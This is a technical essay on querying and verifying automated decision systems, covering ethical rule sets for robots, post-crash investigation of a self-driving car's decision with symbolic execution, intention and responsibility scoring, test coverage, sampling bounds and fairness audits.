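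The fault is easy to miss because every line of the model is plausible by itself. Lights use resources, people need to see in order to leave, and few would object to a ban on using bad means. A reader finds the fault only by following the chain from the switch to people's safety and comparing each link with a general condition stated elsewhere. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) mention a care robot whose ethical principle divides its choices into 13 regions, each with a different combination of ethical features, and they call that case fairly simple.

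Careful consultation beforehand would help, but a developer could also ask people to approve the model's answers about specific scenarios. People need no training in logic to reject an answer like "If there is a fire at night, the house does nothing." They would still have to think of the scenario, or someone would have to generate a wide enough range of scenarios.

Approval of a rule set can also go out of date when the rules change. Dennis and Fisher imagine a system that learns its users' values over time and stores them as readable rules. After each change, it could rerun a set of standard scenarios and alert someone if the new preferences conflicted with standard ethics. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues suggest a similar check for users who edit the rules themselves. If an edit breaks a safety property, the model checker's counterexample helps the user find the mistake.

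### When nobody agrees on the right answer

A scenario can test a rule only if someone knows what should happen in it. In the well-known trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. People disagree about such cases, and small changes in the description alter their answers.

Ethical theories disagree too, even about small matters. *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018) describes a house in which a mother hasn't yet wrapped her Christmas presents. A video game would keep her child quiet, but the model treats playing it as bad for the child. The utilitarian choice is to turn on the game, after which the mother will watch television. The Kantian choice is to turn on the game and remind her about the presents, because wrapping them benefits the child. Under the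 doctrine of double effect, the house should do nothing, because both other options use something bad to achieve something good.

Such disagreement doesn't affect the first kind of property, because an investigator can check that a utilitarian house makes the utilitarian choice without believing the choice is right. The second kind requires an agreed answer, but only in the scenarios chosen for the test. For example, hardly anyone thinks a house should leave its occupants in a fire to save electricity. Dennis lists overriding safety concerns and legal constraints as suitable checks, and both can apply to a system whatever ethical theory it uses.

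The disputed cases therefore have no agreed answer to check against, but querying them is still worthwhile. Lindner and colleagues include a case in which a boat will sink with everyone aboard unless the crew throws the biggest person into the sea. In their model, the principle of double effect permits this, which may surprise anyone who understood the principle as a ban on sacrificing one person to save others. The man would drown anyway if the boat sank, so under the model's definition of a cause, throwing him overboard doesn't count as causing his death. Someone who sees this result can decide whether they want a robot to reason about causes that way, whatever they think of the crew's choice.

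Utilitarianism also permits throwing him overboard. So does the study's third principle, which rules out an option only if an alternative is better in some respect and worse in none. An investigator therefore shouldn't assume that people will accept an action just because several theories permit it. Lindner and colleagues more modestly suggest that the robot could hesitate and ask a human when the theories conflict.

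### Rules that hold to a degree

The models described so far treat every statement as true or false. In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation…*, Dyoub and Lisi (2025) argue that moral judgements are often a matter of degree. They use fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the risk is high" can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1.

In the example, a care robot's patient, a competent adult, refuses medicine. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again now. Nine rules derive the risk from the severity of the illness (low, medium or high) and the patient's mental condition (good, average or bad). Three more rules map the risk to an action. Each rule has a certainty factor, which measures how confident the experts are in it. The degree of truth of a rule's conclusion is the lowest degree of truth among its conditions, multiplied by this factor.

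Dyoub and Lisi query the rules by turning them into a Petri net, a diagram in which circles stand for statements and bars for rules. A token in a circle means its statement holds. When all the circles leading into a bar have tokens, the rule applies and its conclusion gets a token too. Following every rule that can apply produces a graph of all the states the net can reach from a given start. This graph can be used to check what is possible, such as whether a mildly ill patient's refusal can ever lead the robot to try again now.

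The graph also helps to find missing links, contradictions, circular reasoning and redundant rules. Dyoub and Lisi found none of these structural faults in the care robot's rules. They then compared the rules with a reference model based on the judgement of medical experts, and found that the robot ignored the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. The structural check couldn't detect this gap. Under the experts' rules, the robot should try again later if the present risk is low but the long-term consequences are medium or high.

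After adding the missing factor and rule, they ran two test cases. In the first, the illness is severe to degree 0.9 and the patient's mental condition is bad to degree 0.8. The experts require "the risk is high" to exceed 0.7. The relevant rule has a factor of 0.9, so the result is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which passes.

In the second scenario, the severity of the illness is medium to degree 0.9, the patient's mental condition is good to degree 0.8, and the long-term consequences are medium to degree 0.8. The experts require the degree of "try again later" to exceed 0.7. Dyoub and Lisi calculate 0.64 and conclude that the robot's model still contains errors. Their calculation leaves out the last rule's factor of 0.8, which lowers the result to about 0.51 when included.

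A possibility query shows that "try again later" cannot exceed 0.7 for any patient, not just this one. Even if every input were true to degree 1, low risk would reach 0.8 and the action 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The route through medium risk would reach only 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The test therefore fails for every patient, even when it is run on the experts' reference model, which uses the same factors. The experts need to change either a certainty factor or the threshold of 0.7 before they can learn anything about the robot from this test.

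## Questioning a decision after harm has been done

Developers can test a rule set with scenarios before anyone relies on it, but accidents still happen, and an investigator then has to explain one decision. Judson and colleagues built a tool called soid for this. They doubt that anyone could fully verify most complex decision programs in advance, because verification often takes too much computation and people disagree about what the programs should do. Questions after an accident are narrower, since they concern one moment and circumstances close to it.

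### A crash with three possible explanations

In a simulated example from Judson and colleagues, a car with the right of way signals a right turn at an intersection but drives straight on. A self-driving car enters the intersection and the two collide. The self-driving car didn't have the right of way, so it is at fault whatever the reason for its decision. The reason still matters because the law usually punishes deliberate harm more severely than an honest mistake.

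The log of the crash fits three explanations. The car may have driven as a reasonable person would, relying on the other car's signal. It may have driven impatiently, moving regardless of the risk. Or it may have been looking for a chance to crash, perhaps because someone built it for insurance fraud. Judson and colleagues call this last kind of car "pathological".

### From the log to a formula

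The investigator first picks the moment in the log when the car entered the intersection. The log gives a value for every input at that moment, including the other car's position (1.376) and its turn signal (right).

The investigator then relaxes some of these values, for example by allowing any signal or any position from 1.0 to 1.5. This produces a scenario family, a set of cases that one query can cover. KLEE-Float, a symbolic execution tool, turns the program's paths for these cases into formulas, which the solver Z3 uses to answer the question.

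Let φ, M and β be as before, and let F be true only of the logged case. Judson and colleagues prove that the following formulas give the right answers if symbolic execution has captured the program's behaviour exactly.

| Question | Formula | The answer is yes if the formula is |
|---|---|---|
| Did the car do this? | (φ ∧ M) → β | Always true |
| Would it have done this in every altered case? | (φ ∧ ¬F ∧ M) → β | Always true |
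| Might it have done this in at least one altered case? | (φ ∧ ¬F ∧ M) ∧ ((φ ∧ ¬F ∧ M) → β) | True for some values |

The "might" formula simplifies to φ ∧ ¬F ∧ M ∧ β, which is a possibility query with the logged case removed.

A reimplementation of the tool should follow these formulas rather than the paper's printed procedure, which negates the "did" and "would" formulas and then checks whether the result is always true. Taken literally, that procedure would return "no" even when the correct answer is "yes". The negation may be left over from the solver's search for a counterexample.

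Ana's loan application shows why ¬F is needed. Suppose an investigator asks whether the bank would have approved her with a different length of employment, and considers cases with four to six years of employment and the same income and debt ratio. These include her actual case, with four years. Without ¬F, the solver would return that case as a counterexample and answer "no". With ¬F, only five and six years remain, and the answer is "yes".

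The investigator adds each answer to a list of established facts and uses the list to choose the next question. Any concrete case the solver returns may also suggest a question. The investigator decides when to stop.

### What the what-if questions hold fixed

Everything before the chosen moment stays as the log recorded it. At that moment, the investigator can change the facts in any way, even to a situation that the earlier events could not have produced. The outside world then stays unchanged while the program decides, within a time limit that the investigator sets.

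The tool therefore needs no model of traffic, but it can't determine whether a different decision would have prevented the crash. It shows only what the car would have tried to do. Judson and colleagues consider this more useful for understanding purpose, because other drivers and the road also affect what happens.

In the families Judson and colleagues use, each condition concerns a single input. Changing the other car's position leaves its logged speed unchanged, even if a car in the new position would probably have been moving faster or slower. These are altered-input queries, or versions of them in which several inputs vary independently. To ask a causal query, the investigator must also work out and enter the facts that depend on the change. The proofs would also cover conditions that link several inputs, but Judson and colleagues kept the simpler form to make questions easier to write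 and process.

### Telling the three cars apart

Judson and colleagues tested the tool on three cars that all crash in this way. The cars run the same program, but the team trained their decision models with different rewards. The standard car received a heavy penalty for crashing and a reward for speed. The impatient car earned 2,000 points for finishing its journey and lost none for a collision. The pathological car earned 500 points for a collision and only 50 for finishing. It also earned points for waiting at an empty intersection while other cars were waiting to enter.

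Two questions were meant to distinguish them:

- Could a different turn signal have led the car to stay where it was?
- If the car had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling a turn, would it have waited?

A reasonable (standard) car should respond to the signal but has no reason to wait if it arrives first, so the expected answers are "yes, no". An impatient car should go in either case, so the expected answers are "no, no". A pathological car might wait to lure the other car into its path, so the expected answers are "no, yes".

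The table gives the results, with times averaged over ten runs.

| Query | Standard | Impatient | Pathological | Paths | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car move? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | About 4 seconds |
| Might it have stayed put if the signal had been different? | Yes | No | No | 3 | About 8 seconds |
| Might it have stayed put with any signal and the other car anywhere from 1.0 to 1.5? | Yes | No | Yes | 19 | 139 to 280 seconds |

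The set of answers differs for each of the three cars, but the standard car's "yes" in the last row doesn't match the prediction. This is because the position query also leaves the signal free, so its family contains every case from the signal query, including the one in which the standard car stays put. The position query does add information about the pathological car. That car moves under every signal when the other car is at 1.376, so it must be waiting in a case where the other car is somewhere else.

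The position query is also looser than the question it is meant to answer. Judson and colleagues wanted to know whether the car *would* wait in a particular situation, but the result shows only that it *might* wait in some situation from a broader family.

The signal family contains only two cases besides the logged one, so an investigator could get the same answer by running the program twice. Testing every case in the position family would be much harder, because even single precision has over four million numbers from 1.0 to 1.5, and each can occur with three signals. The tool covers all these combinations with 19 paths.

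Tracing those paths took most of the time. For the position query in the table, tracing took between 126 and 254 seconds, while the solver took between 5 and 54. Judson and colleagues also added a third car outside the intersection, which did not affect the decision. The signal query still had only three paths, but the time doubled to about 17 seconds.

They report that asking whether the car would always move takes almost the same time as asking whether it might ever stay put. That holds for the signal family, but in the position family the pathological car took 166 seconds with the first wording and 280 with the second. Almost all of the difference came from tracing paths, which should involve the same work for both wordings, so the wording probably wasn't the cause.

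### What the answers establish about purpose

Judson and colleagues avoid the question of whether a program can have intentions. They point out that a court can't replay a person's thoughts, so it finds that someone caused harm on purpose if the facts show that they acted consistently with that purpose. An investigator can describe a program's behaviour in the same way, and a court can use that description to judge the person or company responsible for the program.

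However, the same behaviour may be consistent with more than one purpose. A car that ignores turn signals because of a fault, but stops when another car is in certain positions, could give the same answers as the pathological car without being designed to cause crashes. The position query, as published, also doesn't change which car has the right of way. Unless the program works that out from the cars' positions, traffic law may simply require the car to wait. An investigator should therefore examine the case the solver returns and ask a narrower "would" question about the suspected trap.

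The researchers also had an advantage that a real investigator would lack: they knew how they had trained each car and could design questions to match. An investigator who had never thought of a car that waits for victims might have asked only about the signal and concluded that the pathological car was impatient.

Even a correct description of the car's purpose leaves legal questions open. Judson and colleagues ask whether a court should be harsher when both the company and its program appear to intend harm than when only one does. They also ask how a court should treat a program that seems to seek crashes because of a software fault, when the company's documents show that it wanted to avoid them. As a starting point, they suggest holding a company responsible for its programs much as it is for people who act on its behalf.

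The factual claims hold only if the log is authentic and the program under investigation is the one that was running in the car. The tool also requires a deterministic program, which always makes the same decision from the same inputs. Judson and colleagues leave deep neural networks to future work, but they show that the method applies beyond driving by using it on a program that misjudges health risks.

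### Whether the investigator steers the finding

The investigator chooses the moment, the scenario family, the decision to ask about and when to stop, and one could object that these choices determine the conclusion. The experiment partly supports this objection. The position query alone returns "yes" for both the standard and the pathological car, so a lawyer who reported only that answer could make the standard car look like one that lies in wait.

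Adding cases to the family can change the answer to a "might" question only from no to yes, and the answer to a "would" question only from yes to no. Suppose we ask whether the bank might have approved Ana with a different income but the same debt ratio and employment. The answer is no for incomes from 20 to 29 thousand, but yes if the range extends to 30 thousand. Someone who wants a yes to a "might" question can therefore keep widening the family until it includes a case that gives one.

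Judson and colleagues considered setting a maximum distance from the logged case but decided against it, because a good measure of distance would be very hard to define for large programs and complicated physical or social situations. They trust an expert to choose sensible scenarios instead.

A better safeguard is to let both sides ask questions, as in a trial. The car's maker could respond to the misleading position result by running the signal query, which shows that the standard car responds to signals. Each side can also inspect the other's scenario families and the concrete cases that the solver returns. Selective questioning can still mislead without making any individual answer false.

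This safeguard works only if both sides have access to the program. Judson and colleagues assume that whoever controls the program will provide it. If a manufacturer lets only its own experts run queries, a crash victim can check the questions they report but can't ask the ones they left out.

### Scoring evidence of intention

Another approach is to let a program generate the scenarios. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023), by some of the same researchers, introduced such a method, and Cano Córdoba (2025) describes it further in the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*.

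The method requires a Markov decision process. This is a model that lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state and the probability of every possible next state. The agent, such as a self-driving car, follows a policy that assigns an action to each state. The investigator specifies a possible goal, such as hitting a pedestrian. For each state, a model checker then calculates three probabilities of reaching that goal:

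- P_max, if the agent did everything it could to reach the goal
- P_min, if it did everything it could to avoid the goal
- P_agent, if it follows its actual policy

Two measures follow from these probabilities:

agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Agency measures how much the agent's choices matter in that state. The intention quotient is 1 if the agent's chance of reaching the goal is as high as possible, and 0 if it is as low as possible.

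Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian. At one moment, P_max is 0.8, P_min is 0.1 and P_agent is 0.7, so the agency is 0.7 and the intention quotient is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. A moment later the car is skidding. P_max is now 0.3, while P_min and P_agent are both 0.2, so the agency is only 0.1 and the quotient is 0. The method scores the whole sequence by weighting each quotient by the agency at that moment, which gives 0.75, compared with 0.43 for a plain average. The car's good behaviour during the skid counts for little because the car had hardly any influence over what happened.

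If the average agency is high enough, a quotient above an upper threshold counts as evidence of intention, and one below a lower threshold counts as evidence against it. Otherwise, the program generates a fixed number of scenarios close to the real events, includes them in the average and checks again. It repeats this until the evidence is sufficient or it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

Cano Córdoba also defines commitment. An agent is committed to a goal if, from some point on, its quotient stays high whenever the goal is still achievable but not yet almost certain. A committed agent can therefore give up on a hopeless goal or turn to something else once success is almost certain.

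The method doesn't require the agent to pursue the goal perfectly. A car might intend to hit someone but fall short of P_max because its training ended early, because it was also pursuing other goals, or because its training environment differed slightly from the model. Cano Córdoba therefore calls the results evidence of intention rather than proof, and notes that an agent acting at random could produce similar evidence.

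Recklessness is harder to separate from intention with this score. A car that speeds through a crossing without regard for pedestrians may be almost as likely to hit one as a car that aims at them. Both would then have high quotients. Adding scenarios helps only if the two cars behave differently in some of them, such as one where a pedestrian stands to one side of the speeding car's route. Judson and colleagues' questions about the signal and the waiting car serve the same purpose.

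Automatic generation reduces the investigator's influence over individual questions, but people still choose the possible goal, the thresholds and the ranges that scenarios are drawn from. They also have to supply the probabilities. If they overestimate how often pedestrians step back from the kerb, every score may be wrong. An investigator using soid doesn't need these probabilities, but gets no estimate of how likely the crash was.

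### Dividing responsibility among several agents

Many accidents involve more than one automated system. Judson and colleagues sketch a case in which a pedestrian crosses against the signal while a truck blocks a self-driving car's view of them. An automated intersection manager misclassifies the pedestrian as a cyclist and sends the car a misleading warning. The car's own sensors later identify the pedestrian correctly, but the car can't avoid the collision.

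An investigator could ask whether the car decided to brake because of the warning, and whether it would have braked harder if the warning had mentioned a pedestrian. Two yes answers would suggest that the manager's mistake contributed significantly. If both answers were no, the mistake had little effect on the car's decisions, which would suggest that the car was responsible. The answers don't measure how much each system contributed.

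Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a way to calculate causal responsibility. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction from different directions and crash unless at least one stops. If they brake, car A has a 20% chance of failing to stop and car B has a 60% chance. Neither car brakes, and they crash.

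The calculation holds some cars to their actual choices and assumes that the others do whatever makes a crash least likely.

| Cars held to their choice not to brake | Lowest possible chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| A only | 0.6 |
| B only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

With neither car held to its choice, both brake, and the chance that both fail to stop is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Mu and Najib then use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among several contributors. It adds the cars one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the chance of a crash:

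A: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64

B: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 belongs to neither car, because that much risk would have existed even if both had braked. Mu and Najib prove that the shares always add up to the avoidable part of the risk, that agents with identical contributions get equal shares, and that an agent whose choices make no difference gets none.

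Car A has the larger share because it was more likely to stop if it braked. Mu and Najib consider this reasonable, since A had more power to prevent the crash. If car B could always stop when it braked, the same calculation would give 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B. But an owner can therefore reduce a car's share by neglecting its brakes. To avoid that, the investigator would have to include maintenance among the choices in the model.

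The shares also don't depend on why each car failed to brake or which one had the right of way. A car whose goal was to crash gets the same share as one whose goal was to save time, if both had the same brakes and made the same choice. Mu and Najib don't claim to have formalised moral responsibility, so a court would need to consider purpose and traffic law separately.

The amount of calculation grows quickly with the number of agents, because the investigator must calculate a figure for every group of them. Two cars form four groups, counting the empty one, and ten cars form 1,024. The investigator must also know each agent's strategy and the probability of every outcome. Querying each car's program could help establish its strategy, but the probability of skidding on snow would have to come from other evidence, such as brake tests.

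## Measuring how much the questions have covered

An investigator can start from the log after a crash, but someone checking the bank's rule in advance has no log and must decide when they have asked enough questions. That depends on coverage, the share of relevant cases that the answers settle.

Coverage can fall short for three reasons.

| Gap | Example at the bank | What can close it |
|---|---|---|
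| Unchecked cases | The investigator tried 1,000 of the 329,640 possible applicants with debt ratios above 60% | An exhaustive answer |
| Unasked questions | Nobody asked whether the bank lends to people who earn less than 24 thousand | More queries |
| Missing facts | The rule has no variable for parental leave | A larger model |

A solver that answers a query exhaustively checks every case in that scenario family, but it doesn't close the other two gaps. Dennis and Fisher's repaired smart home could pass every query about fires and still evacuate people when there was no fire. Dyoub and Lisi's care robot had no variable for the long-term consequences of missing medicine, so no query on its original rules could have covered them.

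Facts missing from the model are the hardest to notice by querying it. Suppose Ben, like Ana, earns 26 thousand, has a debt ratio of 35% and has four years of continuous employment, but only because he started work four years ago. The rule receives the same three numbers for both of them, so any query about Ben is also a query about Ana, even though the norm on parental leave distinguishes between them. An investigator can catch this by checking that the model has a variable for every term in each norm, but this check won't reveal a missing fact that no norm mentions.

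### What a clean sample shows

If an investigator can't get an exhaustive answer, the usual fallback is to try random cases. Let p be the share of cases that break the norm. The chance that n independent random cases all turn out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^{1/n} ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean cases, the investigator can state with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of cases break the norm. The exact requirement is 299 cases for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, as Kaur calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were any higher, a clean run of that length would happen less than 5% of the time.

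The calculation requires a run with no failures, which may be unlikely even for a good system. If 0.5% of cases break the norm, a random sample of 300 cases will contain no failures only 22% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a formula that allows for some failures. An investigator who expects a failure rate of about 0.5% and wants to show that it is below 1% needs roughly 770 cases.

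The bound applies only to the distribution the cases came from. Suppose an investigator draws 300 clean cases from last year's loan applications, when branch staff discouraged anyone with heavy debts from applying. If the bank then moves its applications online, people with heavy debts may start to apply, and the 1% bound doesn't cover them. Kaur points out that, in general, a clean result on the test distribution puts no limit on the failure rate in use unless some assumption links the two distributions.

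Sometimes an investigator knows how the distribution of test cases differs from the distribution in practice and can correct for it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* divides cases into classes and re-weights the results by how often each class should occur in practice. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test cases have debt ratios above 60%, and the bank decides nine of those 900 wrongly and the other 100 correctly. The raw error rate is 0.9%. If only 5% of real applicants have such ratios, the re-weighted rate is 5% of 1%, or 0.05%.

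Similar cases also weaken the bound. If someone writes 30 applications and makes ten slight variants of each, the 300 results are not independent. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 300 cases count as about 158 independent cases, and the bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur regards this as a rough guide, because the correction was designed for variances rather than counts of zero.

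No correction helps if the investigator chose the cases because they would pass. Testing 300 applicants with debt ratios below 60% can't reveal violations of a norm about ratios above 60%, so 3/n is not a valid upper bound on the violation rate for that norm.

### A defect that sampling usually misses

To see how much a random sample can miss, suppose a programmer makes a mistake when adding the 60% cap to the bank's rule. The program skips the cap when the debt ratio is exactly 100% and continuous employment is exactly 40 years:

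d = approve ⇔ (i ≥ 30 ∧ r ≤ 40) ∨ (e ≥ 5 ∧ i ≥ 24 ∧ (r ≤ 60 ∨ (r = 100 ∧ e = 40)))

On the grid of 201 incomes, 101 ratios and 41 lengths of employment, the bank now wrongly approves one applicant for each income from 24 to 200 thousand. That makes 177 violations among 832,341 cases, or about one in 4,700.

| Random cases tried | Chance of missing every violation |
|---|---|
| 300 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 81% |
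| 5,000 | 35% |
| 14,100 | 5% |

An investigator who tries 1,000 cases and finds no violations can conclude that at most 0.3% of the grid breaks the norm. But 0.3% of the grid is about 2,500 applicants, and the norm allows none. The fault in the original rule was much easier to find because it affected 31% of the grid. Nine random cases would have had a 95% chance of revealing it.

Sampling only applicants with ratios above 60% reduces the 14,100 cases to about 5,600. A single possibility query does better. The investigator asks whether the bank can approve anyone with a ratio above 60%, and the solver could return

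i = 24, r = 100, e = 40

The solver finds this applicant because the values 100 and 40 appear in the formula it works on. If the mistake is in the bank's program but not in the model, the query won't find it.

Experienced testers might also catch this defect, because they often try extreme values. The grid has eight corners, and one of them (an income of 200 thousand, a ratio of 100% and 40 years) is a violation. If the programmer had skipped the cap at a ratio of 83% and 17 years instead, there would still be 177 violations but none at a corner, and the possibility query would work just as well.

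### Covering combinations of values

Testers who can't try everything may try every combination of values for a few inputs at a time. Pairwise testing, for example, covers every pair of values for every two inputs. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that runs on three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases. There are 34 valid configurations, but nine tests are enough to cover all the valid pairs. Such a set of tests is called a covering array.

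The case for this approach comes from NIST, the US standards institute, which has studied real failures. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two inputs cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. Bryce, Lei and colleagues report that in a server program, a single value triggered 42% of the failures, combinations of up to two values triggered 70%, and combinations of up to three triggered 89%. They had never seen a failure that needed more than six values.

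The way people write programs may help explain how many inputs are involved in failures. A tutorial by SBA Research (2019) shows results for 7,685 conditions from "if" and "while" statements in aircraft software. The number of variables in each condition followed a similar pattern to the number of inputs involved in failures.

If every fault in a program involved at most t inputs, testing all combinations of t values would be equivalent to testing everything. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) point out that nobody can know t in advance. NIST calls testing combinations of four to six inputs "effectively exhaustive" within reason, but says it doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

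Pairwise testing is inefficient for the loan rule. There are 201 × 101 = 20,301 pairs of income and debt ratio, and each case covers only one of them, so the array needs at least 20,301 cases. That is more than the 14,100 random cases in the table above. The array would include someone with a ratio of 100% and 40 years of employment, but that person might earn less than 24 thousand, and the bank would then refuse them anyway. Covering all combinations of three values would mean testing the whole grid, because the rule has only three inputs.

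Kuhn and colleagues suggest grouping the values of continuous inputs into classes. The thresholds in the correctly repaired rule, which is the one the programmer meant to write, divide applicants into 18 groups. One case from each group could represent them all if the program followed that rule, but the defect affects one in 1,440 applicants in two of the groups. Testing one random applicant from every group would find the defect about once in 720 attempts.

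Pairwise testing works better on ordinary software than on a defect designed to evade it. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 sets of tests on open-source projects and found that the share of value combinations a set covered was a valid predictor of how well it detected faults.

The results were less encouraging for AI models that answer questions about images. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) altered images (such as by blurring them) and questions (such as by adding typing errors) in 20 ways each. This gave 40 single changes and 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions. Of the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly after each change on its own, 26% to 29% failed under at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6% of the individual combinations failed. A low failure rate can therefore affect a large share of users if the failures are spread thinly. About 90% of the failures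 recurred when rerun, so chance variation explains only a small part of the result.

Wan and Wang also compared ways to choose 25 combinations. Pairwise arrays found 53% to 57% of the affected questions, and starting with the strongest changes found 65% to 68%. Trying combinations in an order learned from other models' failures worked best, finding about 80%.

### Branches reached and input space certified

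When the model is program code, an investigator can also measure which branches the test cases have reached. If the programmer wrote the exception for 100% and 40 years as a separate "if", a coverage report would list it as a branch that no test case had reached, and someone could then read it.

Branch coverage can't reveal missing code, however. The bank's original program had six paths and no cap on the second route. Six applicants, one for each path and all with debt ratios of at most 60%, would have reached every branch without revealing the missing cap.

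Researchers have tried similar measures for neural networks, such as the share of neurons that a set of tests activates. Wan and Wang cite evidence that increasing this share doesn't necessarily help testers find more defects, so they measured failures instead.

Verification tools can report the share of the input space they have certified, as Kim and colleagues' tool does for fairness. Unlike branch coverage, this figure counts only cases the tool has settled. But a high share is not enough for a norm that must hold without exception. If a tool certified 99.9% of the loan grid and then ran out of time, the remaining 0.1% would contain 832 cases, which could include all 177 violations. The investigator should therefore check where the undecided cases are as well as how many there are.

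### Auditing with few queries

Auditors often can't read the model and have to pay for each query. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies how such an auditor could estimate the gap between two groups' approval rates. With random sampling, the number of queries grows with 1/ε², where ε is the largest error the auditor will accept. Keeping the error within one percentage point therefore takes on the order of 10,000 queries.

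An auditor who knows what kind of model the company uses may need fewer queries. Suppose the auditor knows that a lender approves everyone above a single income cut-off, somewhere from 0 to 201 thousand. Asking about an income in the middle of the range rules out half of the 202 possible cut-offs. Eight queries, each in the middle of the remaining range, identify the cut-off, and the auditor can then work out the approval rate for any group whose incomes are known.

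Yan and Zhang generalise this idea. The auditor keeps track of all the models that agree with the answers so far and calculates the largest and smallest gaps among them. Once these differ by no more than 2ε, their midpoint is accurate to within ε. Until then, the auditor chooses the query that leaves the fewest further queries in the worst case. Finding that query is computationally intractable, so Yan and Zhang also provide a practical algorithm that may need more queries.

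This method has another advantage over random sampling. A company could pass an audit and then switch to a less fair model that gives the same answers to the audited queries. The auditor's estimate would still be accurate if the new model were of the same known kind, because the calculation already allowed for such models.

The advantage disappears for very flexible models. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that if a company's models could fit any set of answers, no strategy protects against such a switch better than random sampling. In that case, the auditor can't learn anything about one applicant from an answer about another. Yan and Zhang found that random sampling can be close to the best possible method for complex models, even when the auditor isn't worried about a switch.

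Later methods use approximations to get around this. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in how well a model ranks cases from each group. They used small language models to imitate the one under audit, training one to have the largest gap between groups that the answers so far allowed and another to have the smallest. They then queried the audited model on the cases where the two imitations disagreed most.

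| Model under audit | Queries with this method | Queries with stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector with a deliberately added bias | 144 | 5,956 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 340 | 1,748 |

Both rows show the average number of queries needed to bring the error down to 0.02. At a looser target of 0.05, the reduction in queries for GPT-4.1-mini was much smaller, from 212 to 148. Hartmann and colleagues warn that their bounds apply only to the chosen measure, the audited distribution and the moment of the audit. When the imitation differs greatly from the real model, they regard the bounds as a working estimate rather than a guarantee.

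In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) ask a company about people from different groups together. The company reveals only how its treatment of them compares, which protects its model from copying. In case the company falsifies some answers, the auditor asks several similar questions and takes the most common answer. In one experiment on criminal-risk data, the auditor's error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021 when the company could falsify answers with a probability of 40%. The method works only if similar questions mostly have the same true answer and the company falsifies less than half of the answers.

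All these methods estimate averages, so they suit a norm that approval rates should be similar, but not a norm that something must never happen. The planted defect changes the bank's approval rate on the grid by only 0.02 percentage points, far too little for an audit with an error of one point to detect.

### Answers that are true for an empty reason

A query can pass simply because its scenario is impossible, like the query about applicants who earn both less than 24 thousand and more than 30 thousand. Mismatched units can have the same effect. For example, if the bank's model stores debt ratios as fractions from 0 to 1, no applicant has r > 60.

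Engineers call this vacuity, and *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces the problem to a 1994 paper that named it "antecedent failure".

The formal definition of vacuity covers more than empty scenarios. *LASA* (2025) explains that a system satisfies a formula vacuously if the formula is true and some part of it doesn't affect whether it is true. For example, an investigator might ask whether the bank refuses everyone who earns less than 24 thousand and has a debt ratio above 60%. The answer is yes, and the grid contains many such people. But the bank refuses everyone who earns less than 24 thousand, whatever their debts, so the debt condition makes no difference. The query would pass even if the bank had no cap on debt.

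An investigator can find unneeded conditions in a query by removing one at a time and rerunning it. If the query still passes, the removed condition wasn't needed. Checking a formula this way typically multiplies the work by about the number of its parts, although formulas that repeat the same part can be much harder.

An unnecessary condition can be deliberate. The investigator may have wanted to know only about low earners with heavy debts. The answer about them is correct, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the cap works.

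According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), checking for vacuity is now standard in commercial model checkers, but there is no equivalent for the handwritten checks people use on AI agents' work. People who write their own queries for a general-purpose solver also have to add a vacuity check themselves.

### Planting faults to test the questions

Another way to test a list of questions is to break the model on purpose and see whether any answer changes. Software testers call this mutation testing, and they call each broken version a mutant.

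Suppose the list for the correctly repaired loan rule contains three questions:

- Can the bank approve anyone with a debt ratio above 60%? (No)
- Can it approve anyone who earns less than 30 thousand? (Yes)
- Does it approve everyone who earns at least 30 thousand and has a debt ratio of at most 40%? (Yes)

The investigator then plants five faults, one at a time.

| Planted fault | Question whose answer changes |
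|---|---|
| The program skips the cap at a ratio of 100% and 40 years | Anyone above 60%? |
| The first route requires an income of 31 thousand | Everyone with at least 30 thousand and at most 40%? |
| The cap on the second route is 50% | None |
| The second route requires six years of employment | None |
| The first route allows ratios up to 45% | None |

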